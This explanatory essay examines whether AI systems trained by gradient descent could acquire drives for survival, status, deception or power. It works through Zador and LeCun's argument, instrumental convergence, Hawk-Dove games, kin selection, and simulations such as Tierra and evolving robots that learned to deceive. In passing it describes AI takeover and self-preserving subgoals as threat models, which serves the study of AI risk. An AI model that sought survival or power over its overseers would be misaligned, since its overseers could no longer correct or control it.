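# Population Competition and Single Training Runs as Sources of Social and Power-Seeking Traits in AI

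## The argument that AI lacks the competitive history behind human social motives

Many social animals, including humans, seek status, deceive others and build coalitions. Biologists usually explain these traits by competition among individuals that reproduce. Traits spread when they helped an animal leave more offspring than its neighbours, and in social species some of those traits were social. Engineers instead make an AI system by writing a program with many adjustable numbers and tuning those numbers, step by step, to improve its score on some task. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a system made this way will come to want survival, rank or power, and this is part of why they disagree about how dangerous very capable machines would be.

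In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short opinion piece on Scientific American's blog network, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that AI will not develop a drive to dominate because it did not evolve through competition as humans did. Steven Pinker had already made a similar argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, comparing the fear of a robot takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. The dispute is still open. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, was asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, and he based his answer on the subgoals that a sufficiently intelligent agent can set itself. LeCun still holds his view, and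 in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he predicted that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems outdo scientists at research.

### The argument, premise by premise

Zador and LeCun's case has four steps.

1. Intelligence is a means. It is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.
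2. In living things the goals came from natural selection. Survival and propagation are instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.
3. People link intelligence with dominance because of their own ancestry. Among primates, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped its owners reproduce.
4. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

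From these steps Zador and LeCun concluded that intelligence is not tied to survival in AI, that it can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that an accidental AI takeover is unlikely. They still expected people to turn AI into weapons and expected it to displace workers, and they allowed that robot armies might fight a world war, though under human command.

Step 3 explains why people would believe intelligence and dominance are linked even if they were not, but it does not show that they are unlinked. To argue that, Zador and LeCun turned to other intelligent animals. By their account, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy or matriarch. Male elephants live in looser groups and fight often, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone; the females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over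 access to females. Zador and LeCun took this to suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They cited no field studies to support these descriptions.

If its details are right, the comparison supports the modest point that intelligence alone does not produce the urge to dominate, since male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence but a great deal in how much they fight over rank. But every animal in the comparison evolved, so it cannot show what an unevolved mind would lack. The comparison is also only about dominance. The article's subtitle refers to a survival instinct "that leads to the impulse to dominate others", but the elephants and orangutans are evidence against that link, since on Zador and LeCun's own premises all of them have the instinct and only some have the impulse. The two drives probably need separate explanations,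 since the survival instinct is as old as life, while the impulse to dominate belongs to animals whose success depends on beating their own kind.

LeCun has since put more weight on design. Futurism quoted a post in which he described humans as a social species with evolved drives for dominance or submission, and added that "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In another post, which The Decoder covered in *Apex species*, he wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". A drive to submit offers a different reassurance from the absence of a drive to dominate, because engineers have to install it and the reassurance depends on their skill. The 2019 article contains both ideas, but only the argument that AI lacks a competitive history applies to a system whose makers gave its motives no attention.

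### What natural selection requires

Step 4 depends on what counts as natural selection. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness, or differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be genetic or cultural. In a later version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints, he called the three conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection.

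Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off his list of conditions for natural selection. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but selection still occurs because one strain divides faster. Suppose they start in equal numbers, one dividing every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours, each original cell of the faster strain has become 64 cells and each of the slower strain has become 16, so the faster strain's share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

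Natural selection is a broader category than population competition, in which many varying individuals are copied or discarded according to how they fare against one another. In a broth where no rival affects a bacterium's growth, selection favours quick division but not competing for rank. When biologists attribute dominance or deception to "evolution", most of the explanation is rivalry, and a process could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection yet involve very little rivalry.

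### Gradient descent in outline

Most current AI models are neural networks, large formulas whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training begins with a measure of error. For each parameter the computer works out how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly; the list of all these sensitivities is the gradient. The procedure then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats. In symbols,

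$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step. With a single parameter $w$ and an error of $(w-3)^2$, a start at 0 and a step size of 0.1 take $w$ to 0.6, then to 1.08, and on towards 3. A chatbot has billions of parameters and a messier error, but the loop is the same. In one common form of chatbot training, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, people rate the model's outputs, and the training adjusts the parameters so that good outputs score higher and bad ones lower.

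A single training run of this kind has one set of parameters and no rival lineage. Zador and LeCun did not describe this procedure in their article, but it makes step 4 plausible. In a subsequent Facebook exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun added that nearly all AI systems learn in advance and then carry out the task with no regard to the objective, so they cannot spontaneously depart from it. He was describing the systems of 2019, and he made an exception for games and simple simulations, where machines could already find new strategies on their own.

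### Drives and strategies

Poker is one of those games. In July 2019, Facebook's research lab and Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. According to Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Pluribus learned by playing copies of itself for eight days. It then played thousands of hands against 15 expert players over 12 days, and they found no weakness to exploit. Pluribus sometimes bluffs, betting on a weak hand because the bet can make an opponent fold.

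Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and a player with a worthless hand bets 100. The player gains 100 if the one remaining opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so the bluff makes a profit on average when the opponent folds more than half the time. If the player bets on every weak hand, opponents learn to call, and each bluff then loses 100 chips. Facebook AI's *Pluribus, first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* makes the same point, that occasional bluffing can work but constant bluffing is predictable and expensive.

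Bluffing of this sort is a strategy, a behaviour that an agent uses because it works in a given situation. A drive is a lasting motive that an agent pursues across situations, such as wanting status for its own sake. Someone with a drive to deceive would keep bluffing at a table where everybody calls, and would also deceive people outside the game. But persistent bluffing alone is poor evidence of a drive. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not adjust to its opponents, so it would have kept bluffing and losing chips against an opponent who always called, without any motive to deceive. Better evidence of a drive would be the same motive in quite different situations, where the behaviour had never worked.

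Zador and LeCun's argument is about drives, and it does not rule out an AI that misleads others without any evolved motive. Pluribus, which came out of LeCun's own company two months before their article, misled its opponents in this way. LeCun gave a partial answer in the Facebook debate, where he held that subgoals, the aims an agent adopts on the way to something else, influence behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. He argued that if clever animals took up domination merely because it was useful, orangutans would do it. But orangutans live alone, with few others to dominate and little to gain from trying, so they are weak evidence about what a clever agent does when power is useful.

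### Sufficient, or necessary?

The argument that AI will lack social drives because it has no history of competition holds only if competition is necessary for those drives. Most of the evidence from animals concerns what competition produces, so it bears on whether competition is sufficient, meaning that status-seeking and similar traits appear wherever individuals compete to leave copies. Even if competition is sufficient, the same traits could arise without it. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer, but people who have never smoked can also get it.

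Zador and LeCun never argue that evolution is necessary for a survival instinct. They go from the claim that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct" to the claim that the systems will not have one, and most of their critics have attacked that step. On a charitable reading, the step is smaller. The article calls a takeover unlikely, not impossible, so the premise may only be that no other source is likely to supply the missing drives. One counterexample would not refute that weaker premise, which depends on how easily other sources produce these drives and how strong the resulting motives are.

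In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich sort the replies to Zador and LeCun into two groups. The first, instrumental convergence, holds that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so an advanced system may seek them without having evolved to. The second, which Dan Hendrycks has set out at length, denies step 4 and holds that AI development in a competitive economy meets Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich set aside the first reply and answer Hendrycks by arguing that selection is not sufficient to produce a drive for survival and resources. Breeders also let only the "fittest" reproduce, they point out, and can make docility the test of fitness. If they are right, Zador and LeCun's optimism is compatible with some competition among AI systems, but this argument does not answer the objection from instrumental convergence.

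### Four questions for any process

Natural evolution, dog breeding, a single training run, and a poker program playing copies of itself differ in several ways that words like "selection" and "competition" obscure. Four questions distinguish these processes.

1. Does the score depend on rivals? In Lewontin's broth it does not. In poker it does, and a good bluffing rate against one set of opponents can be ruinous against another. Biologists speak of frequency-dependent selection when the payoff of a trait depends on how common it and its rivals are, and Lewontin thought that dependence on the make-up of the population was common in nature and might even be the rule. Without it, two sides have nothing to adapt to in each other, and an arms race cannot start.

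2. Are winners copied? Where they are, anything that gets its bearer copied will spread, whether or not it helps with a task, and staying in existence becomes part of success. A process that keeps revising one set of parameters has no such side entrance.

3. Does the process change behaviour, or the reward function itself? The reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behaviour during learning. Evolution shaped what animals find rewarding, and each animal then learned how to get it. Engineers usually write the reward function, or train it from people's ratings, and then let training change the behaviour. LeCun drew comfort from this in the 2019 debate: schooling and law can only work on human objectives from outside, he argued, whereas engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. A process that rewrites the reward function is the more obvious source of drives. One that changes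 behaviour alone will readily produce strategies, and whether these ever harden into drives is a harder matter.

4. Who sets the criterion of success? In the wild nobody does, and survival and reproduction fill the gap. A breeder or an engineer can choose something else, which is why Boudry and Friederich expect selection under human direction to favour different traits. The choice can still be a poor one. LeCun mentioned in the debate that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, as an example of people correcting an objective once its bad effects showed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that this made his point for him: the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and had found out afterwards.

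## How competition produces status-seeking, deception and coalitions in evolving populations

Biologists have worked out how competition in a population of wild animals can lead to fighting, bluffing and ganging up, but also to a good deal of restraint. Much of this work uses small games with invented numbers. In the simplest, two animals want the same piece of food.

### Hawks, Doves and restraint

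Suppose the food adds 2 units of reproductive success and a serious injury subtracts 4. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove makes threatening displays but runs away if the other animal attacks. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the food and the Dove gets nothing. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time, so each averages 1. When two Hawks meet, each also wins half the time, but the loser is seriously injured, so each averages half of 2 minus half of 4, which is −1.

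| Payoff to | meeting a Hawk | meeting a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| a Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither strategy is better in itself. If a share $p$ of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$\text{Hawk: } -p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p, \qquad \text{Dove: } 1 - p.$$

When Hawks are rare, they get a payoff of nearly 2 while Doves get 1, so Hawks spread. They decline once nearly everyone is a Hawk, because they then get −1 while Doves get 0. The population settles at $p = 1/2$, where the two payoffs are equal. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general rule: when the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by that loss.

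At the balance point every animal averages 0.5, half of what it would get in a population of Doves. Selection cannot return the population to all Doves, because a lone Hawk among Doves earns twice what they do. This is a simple example of frequency-dependent selection, in which aggression persists even though it benefits nobody on average.

The two-strategy game simplifies an earlier, richer model from Maynard Smith and Price's *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They wanted to explain why some animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but don't attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. Biologists at the time usually said that such restraint was good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could be good for the individual. They looked for an evolutionarily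 stable strategy, which is roughly one that no mutant strategy can outperform once most of the population uses it.

They programmed five strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. A win was worth 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of causing such an injury. Hawk always attacked. Mouse never attacked and fled from any opponent that did. Bully attacked but backed down if its opponent hit back. Retaliator fought gently until its opponent attacked, then attacked back. Prober-Retaliator did the same, but occasionally attacked first to see whether it could get away with it.

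In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5, while a Mouse averaged 19.5 by leaving. Retaliator was stable because no other strategy beat its average of 29.0 among Retaliators, though Mouse equalled it. But if Mice made up more than 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator became the most common type. Maynard Smith and Price noted that any real population contains young, old and sick animals that behave like Mice regardless of their genes.

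So selection can work against all-out aggression even when it acts on individuals rather than for the good of the species. A readiness to hit back spread in the simulation, along with a habit of testing rivals for weakness. But this result depended on the chance of injury and the payoffs. If each dangerous move has a 90 per cent chance of causing injury, the first blow nearly decides the contest and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also wins if retreating does an animal as much harm as an injury, as it might in a species whose males get a single fight in a lifetime. Competition has no single characteristic product, so predicting its effects requires knowing what the contestants stand to win and lose.

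### Bluffs, and motives that are hard to fake

In the simulation, the best response to a Hawk was to retreat at once. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if animals can recognise and avoid a reckless fighter, a cautious animal gains by looking reckless. The threat displays of some species resemble maniacal fury. But once most of the animals that look furious are bluffing, others gain by challenging them, so bluffing becomes less useful as it becomes more common.

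Maynard Smith and Price found a related pressure towards concealment in contests where neither side can injure the other and victory goes to whoever holds out longer. Let the prize be worth $v$, and measure waiting by what it costs. An animal that always gives up at the same point loses to a rival that waits slightly longer, so no fixed limit is stable. The stable behaviour is to draw the limit $x$ at random, with probability density

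$$p(x) = \frac{1}{v}\,e^{-x/v}.$$

With this distribution, the chance of giving up in the next moment is the same however long the animal has already waited, so a rival learns nothing by watching. The average limit is $v$. A contest between two such animals ends when the first gives up, by which point each has lost $v/2$ on average, so together they lose on average as much as the prize is worth.

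Maynard Smith and Price also suggested how a lasting motive could work better than a calculated display. If rivals discount pretended rage, an animal may gain from real rage, provided that it shows the rage in a way that a calm animal could not copy. Their possible example was musth, a periodic state of adult male elephants in which glands at the temples secrete a dark fluid that runs down the face. Other elephants avoid a male in musth, and he may keep some of the rank he gained after the state has passed, but they gave no measurements of breeding success. The reasoning applies well beyond elephants. If rivals can tell that an animal would abandon a threat under pressure, the threat fails, so a real drive to fight even at a loss can succeed where a strategy, in the sense used earlier for poker, would not.

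A simpler mechanism probably explains more of the status-seeking. Animals cannot calculate how a given fight will affect their number of descendants. They act on hunger, fear, lust and, in many social species, something like a desire for rank, and selection preserves the motives that have, on average, led to offspring. Where rank brings food, safety and mates, a general desire for it may work better than judging each case separately. The games do not show that such a desire evolves, because a Hawk in a payoff table is only a rule for behavior. The same rule could describe an animal that wants to dominate or one that merely loses its temper.

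### Relatives

Every rival so far has been a stranger. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection will favour helping another individual at a cost to oneself. Let $c$ be the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to the recipient, both in reproductive success, and $r$ their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. Helping spreads when

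$$rb - c > 0.$$

Full siblings ordinarily have a relatedness of 1/2. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, since half of three exceeds one. If the sister could raise only one more, the rule would not be satisfied. This is kin selection. It requires only that a gene for helping tends to benefit carriers of the same gene, so the helper needs no affection or calculation. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general version of the rule covers all natural selection, including cases where $r$ is zero, and that biologists still argue about how much it explains because it is so abstract.

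Relatedness also changes the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose that with probability $r$ an animal meets its own type for certain, as might happen when contests often take place within families, and that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The payoffs become

$$\text{Hawk: } -r + (1-r)(2-3p), \qquad \text{Dove: } r + (1-r)(1-p).$$

Setting them equal gives $(1-r)(1-2p) = 2r$, and therefore

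$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0$, half the population are Hawks, as before. The share falls to about 36 per cent at $r = 1/8$, the relatedness of first cousins, and to 17 per cent at $r = 1/4$, that of half-siblings. It reaches zero at $r = 1/3$, and above that Hawks cannot establish themselves. This happens because higher relatedness makes each type more likely to meet its own kind, so Hawks are harmed by more fights while Doves benefit from more peaceful encounters.

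The food is as scarce in this version as in the first, and the fights are as dangerous. Only the pattern of who meets whom has changed, and that is enough to remove the fighting. The effect is confined to the circle within which the relatives meet, however. Nothing in the rule makes an animal gentle towards outsiders, and brothers who spare each other can make reliable partners against a third party. (Copies of a single AI model resemble a family with $r = 1$, at least on the surface.)

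### Arms races

The Hawk-Dove game reaches an equilibrium because its strategies are fixed. When traits can keep improving, an improvement on one side can make the other side's current traits inadequate. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out this idea in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). Faster foxes kill the slower rabbits, the surviving rabbits have faster offspring, and slow foxes then go hungry. After many generations, both animals may run much faster than their ancestors while the foxes catch about as many rabbits as before.

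The two sides seldom face equal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit that loses the race loses its life, while a fox that loses it only loses a dinner. A gene for slowness therefore harms a rabbit more than a fox, and this difference tends to keep rabbits ahead. The principle also helps explain how specialised predators can fool prey with tricks that look obvious, since a prey species that rarely meets such a predator is under little pressure to get better at detecting the trick.

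Deception lends itself to this kind of race because a signal works only as long as others respond to it. If false alarms become common, listeners that ignore alarms do better, and false alarms stop working. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, note that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication, since countervailing selection keeps most signalling within a species honest. Within a species, each animal sometimes sends signals and sometimes receives them, so selection can improve skill in both deceiving and detecting deception in the same line of descent.

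An arms race can also stop, because at some point the next improvement takes more resources than it brings in. Greater speed requires more muscle, for example, and a better liar may need a larger brain. Rivalry can start two sides adapting to each other, but the course of the race depends on how many resources each improvement takes.

### Rank and alliances depend on memory

Maynard Smith and Price assumed that the animals in their model remembered nothing from earlier contests. No animal in the model can have a rank, because even opponents it has just beaten don't remember losing to it.

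Once animals recognise one another, the loser of one fight can give way to the winner the next time they meet, which spares both the risk of injury. A win is then worth more than the food at stake, because it also brings the loser's deference later. Onlookers raise its value further. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extended the Hawk-Dove game to include bystanders that watch a fight and adjust their behaviour towards the contestants, as animals of some species do. If future deference adds 1 to the value of every win in the earlier example, the prize is worth 3 instead of 2, and with the harm from injury still set at 4, the stable share of Hawks rises from one half to three quarters. Animals would then be fighting partly over status, and a fight could be worthwhile even when the food alone would not justify it.

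Memory also makes alliances worth having. Suppose three equally strong animals compete for a prize of 6. Each expects 2 if they all compete alone, but two of them can join forces, drive off the third and take 3 each. The third animal, left with nothing, can then offer one of the partners 4 and keep 2 for itself, and both gain from the switch. Whoever is left out of the new pair can do the same, so no division of the prize is safe from a better offer as long as any two animals can beat the third.

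In that situation, physical strength matters little. An animal benefits from knowing who sides with whom, being a welcome partner, and hiding any plan to switch sides. If others remember past betrayals, it also benefits from being loyal, or at least appearing so. These pressures arise only among animals that meet repeatedly.

Animals can also exploit their partners' cooperation. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* presents a model in which animals cooperate only if their partners do too. An animal can then gain by appearing to cooperate while holding back, so selection favours investment in deception. Deception persists in the model only if it works less well as it becomes more common. The model predicts that species with more ways of cooperating will deceive more often. If this is right, some of the cunning that people attribute to rivalry comes from cooperation.

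### Did rivalry make primates clever?

The importance of alliances suggests that social life should reward intelligence, and for decades many primatologists thought social life explained the large brains of monkeys and apes. On this view, usually called the social brain hypothesis, primates needed big brains to keep track of companions, form coalitions and outwit rivals. Because their rivals were also becoming more intelligent, the pressure to evolve greater intelligence would never end.

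*Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) provides some of the most direct evidence. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain, which handles much of an animal's learning and information processing. According to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, Byrne and Corp compared 18 species from all the major branches of the primates and found that those with a larger neocortex practised more deception. They suggested that deception probably depends on rapid learning and wide social knowledge, and that neocortex size may limit both.

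A correlation of this kind cannot show which came first. Competing with deceptive rivals may have favoured bigger brains, or bigger brains may have evolved for other reasons and then made deception easier. The number of species was also small, as it was in much of the field. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*, earlier studies of primate brain size used at most 43 species.

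In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien recalls becoming suspicious, as a doctoral student at New York University, when she noticed that two earlier studies contradicted each other. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where both sexes take several mates, yet both claimed support for the social brain hypothesis. She, Scott Williams and James Higham gathered data on more than 140 species and tested diet against several measures of social life, controlling for body size and how closely the species were related. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017) reports that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system explained the differences. Fruit is patchy in space and time and often has to be removed from a protective skin, so getting it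 may take more thought. It is also richer food than leaves, which helps to meet the energy needs of a large brain.

This seriously weakens the claim that group living drove primate brains to expand. It weakens Byrne and Corp's finding less, because that finding concerned the neocortex and rates of deception rather than the whole brain and group size. A species could have evolved a large brain because it ate fruit, then used that brain to deceive its companions. DeCasien thinks something similar is possible for humans, with selection for technical innovation coming first and the social uses later.

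In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a model of growth to try to identify what caused human brain size to evolve. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it stores skills that help her obtain energy. She may face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of these four challenges and looked for the mix that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

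The model's best fit was about 60 per cent solitary challenges from nature, 30 per cent cooperative ones and 10 per cent competition between groups, with roughly no competition between individuals. That mix produces an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the actual figure of about 1.3. Cooperation made brains smaller because an animal with a skilled partner needs less skill of its own. Under some assumptions about the benefits of skill, competition between individuals produced larger brains but bodies smaller than those of modern humans. Under others, it made both brains and bodies smaller. When competition between groups was combined with a lot of cooperation, arms races occurred but did not produce stable large brains. Instead, brain size cycled or growth collapsed. Growth collapsed when big-brained competitors made energy so hard to get that females did better to breed early and stop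 putting energy into their own growth.

The near-zero share for individual rivalry comes from a model that measures success in energy and contains only females, so it leaves out the contests over mates that are common among male animals. It also models brain size rather than aggression, and small-brained animals can be very aggressive. González-Forero and Gardner called their analysis "an illustrative starting point". They also found that human-sized brains appeared only when young individuals could keep benefiting from learning, which they thought culture might have made possible. Ecology may therefore explain human brain size only in combination with a social process, though that process would be teaching rather than rivalry.

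The dispute bears on the third step of Zador and LeCun's argument, that intelligence was a key to social dominance among primates. If diet was the main driver of primate intelligence, then intelligence had less to do with dominance than they supposed, which fits their larger claim that the two are separable. But this result should also worry them, because an animal that became clever by finding fruit and then proved able to deceive would be a case of general ability turning to social manipulation without a long history of selection for it. Byrne and Corp's correlation is equally consistent with this account and the older one.

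### Deceivers that live alone

Some animals that deceive well have hardly any social life, with no companions to outrank or allies to betray. An anglerfish waits on the sea floor and dangles a fleshy lure above its mouth. Adult bolas spiders hunt alone at night and give off a scent like a female moth's, which draws male moths within reach of a sticky thread.

These cases are hard to explain with any theory that derives deception from living in groups. The theory of arms races fits them much better. A moth that could tell the spider's scent from a female's would leave more offspring, and a spider with a better imitation would eat more moths. Such an arms race requires only a conflict of interest and a victim that acts on signals, so it can occur between solitary animals.

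Deception can evolve without a drive for status. A spider can inherit an effective way to deceive moths without any wish to deceive or interest in rank, but the method works only on moths. Primate deception is more flexible, since a monkey can learn whom to mislead and when.

### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers can use computers to test whether competition is sufficient for a social trait by starting a population from nothing, imposing competition and waiting to see whether the trait evolves. Living animals don't allow this because every one has a long and mostly unrecorded ancestry.

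The ecologist Thomas Ray evolved self-copying programs in a system called Tierra, which he described in 1991. It started with a single program, 80 instructions long, in a block of computer memory. The program copied itself, its descendants did the same, and random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest. Ray set no task or score, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

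Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying, so it found that code in a neighbouring program and ran it to reproduce. Because it was short, it reproduced quickly. Parasites could not take over entirely because they needed hosts, so their success depended on how common they were. Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved to overcome it. Other hosts captured the processing time of any parasite that tried to use them, so that the parasite copied the host instead of itself. In some runs, Ray found programs that could reproduce only in groups of their own kind, and later small cheats that inserted themselves into these groups and exploited their cooperation.

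Tierra is strong evidence that copying and scarcity can generate exploitation and an arms race without a designer asking for either. Ray's design did make exploitation possible, since programs could read and run each other's instructions, though not overwrite them. A string of 45 instructions also has no motives, and the strategies that evolved were fixed, much more like the spider's scent than a primate's ambitions.

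Experiments with robots let researchers vary the conditions one at a time. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten wheeled robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. In each short time step, a robot gained a point at the food or lost one at the poison. It could also shine a blue light that the others could see. Shining the light did not lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted round the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. An artificial genome encoded the thirty connection strengths that controlled everything a robot did.

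The first generation had random genomes. For 500 generations, the program selected a fifth of the robots as parents and mixed and mutated their genomes. Floreano and colleagues varied whether each colony consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether the parents were the best individuals in the whole population or all the members of the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies in every run.

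| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clones | helpful signals | helpful signals |
| Ten unrelated robots | misleading signals | helpful signals |

In three of the combinations, the robots evolved either to signal food, by shining near it and approaching blue light, or to signal poison, by shining near it and avoiding blue light. These colonies gathered more than control colonies whose lights did not work. Among clones under colony selection, 12 of the 20 runs ended with food signals and eight with poison signals. The food signallers scored higher on average (259.6 against 197.0), but no run switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response would have broken communication for everybody.

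In all 20 runs, unrelated robots under individual selection tended to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20, the robots were attracted to blue light, so the signal led others the wrong way, and these colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Floreano and colleagues traced this to the early generations, when robots shone their lights at random. Because robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light was there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Deceptive robots then exploited this attraction. It weakened during the last 200 generations, which suggests that the deceived robots had begun to adapt.

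The arena, food and robot hardware were the same in all four combinations. Either close relatedness or selection of whole colonies was enough to prevent deception, which evolved only where neither applied. This clearly demonstrates that the right kind of competition suffices for deceptive signalling. It also undercuts the claim that any competition suffices, because the colonies in the right-hand column of the table were competing with each other throughout. *After 150 years of watching* observes that the robots also show that simple behaviour can work as deception, so comparisons between species should consider how complex the deception is and whether it carries over from one context to another.

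Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the treacherous case more closely. The robots were unrelated, and the best individuals reproduced. The researchers measured how well the direction of the blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the robots became better at finding the food and crowded around it, this measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It then fell sharply over the next 30 generations, because robots that stayed dark near the food attracted fewer competitors. By the end, 61.5 per cent of the robots never emitted light when they were at the food.

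Concealment never became complete, because selection for it weakened as it spread. As the light revealed less, other robots paid less attention to it, so a robot lost less by shining. About 11 per cent of the robots still shone more than half the time when they were at the food. The population also kept a wide range of responses to the light, with some robots approaching it and others avoiding it.

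Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used a similar method to test Hamilton's rule quantitatively. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item, a robot could keep the reward or give it up so that the other seven shared a different reward. The researchers set the cost and benefit of sharing through the sizes of the two rewards, and set relatedness through the number of clones in a group. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios to make 25 treatments, and evolved 20 separate populations in each for 500 generations.

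Under Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when $r$ exceeds $c/b$, and it did in every case. Below that threshold, sharing nearly vanished. When $r$ equalled $c/b$, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half while individual populations drifted widely, as expected if sharing made no difference to a robot's success. Biologists can seldom measure costs and benefits in real animals well enough to run such a test. The robots had only 33 connections each and could not recognise kin, so the result confirms that selection can produce altruism in agents too simple to care about others.

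*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that when helping put the helper at a disadvantage, pairs of unrelated robots without memory evolved to help each other less than chance would produce, while pairs of clones evolved to help a great deal. Cooperation evolves more easily when it directly benefits both partners. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment by Waibel and colleagues, with tokens too heavy for one robot to push. When the arena contained only these tokens, the robots evolved to push together. When it also contained small tokens that a robot could push alone for its own benefit, unrelated robots pushed those instead, and only related robots kept pushing the heavy ones.

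Joint pushing is not yet a coalition, in which partners combine against a third party and may later change sides. Waibel and colleagues used identical robots that could not remember past encounters, and the 2007 robots could only briefly remember having touched food or poison, so none of them could tell a rival from a friend. The robots had no ranks to compete over, and these experiments don't show how much competition would make status worth seeking for a machine that can remember.

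## What changes when one model is trained by gradient descent

Floreano and colleagues' robots ran on very small neural networks. Gradient descent also trains neural networks, but it changes their weights differently than evolution does, and most of the difference is visible in a single step.

### One step of training

A language model first learns to predict text. Suppose it has to predict the last word of the training sentence "The cat sat on the mat". It gives every word it knows a score, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the score. Suppose the model knows only three words and gives "mat" 20 per cent, "dog" 50 per cent and "moon" 30 per cent. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability. Under gradient descent on this error, the score for "mat" should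 rise in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the scores for "dog" and "moon" should fall in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 46, 31 and 23 per cent.

A real model computes its scores from billions of parameters. The computer corrects these parameters by working backwards through the network, and the new values overwrite the old. Later training on rated answers works the same way, with a reward function supplying the score.

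We can ask the same four questions about the training step in the cat example. The model's score does not depend on rivals, because "mat" was the right word whatever other models predicted. No winner gets copied, because there is only one model. The three words compete for probability, but they are only possible outputs of this one model. The step changes the model's behaviour but not the error formula. Engineers set the criterion of success when they chose the formula and the documents.

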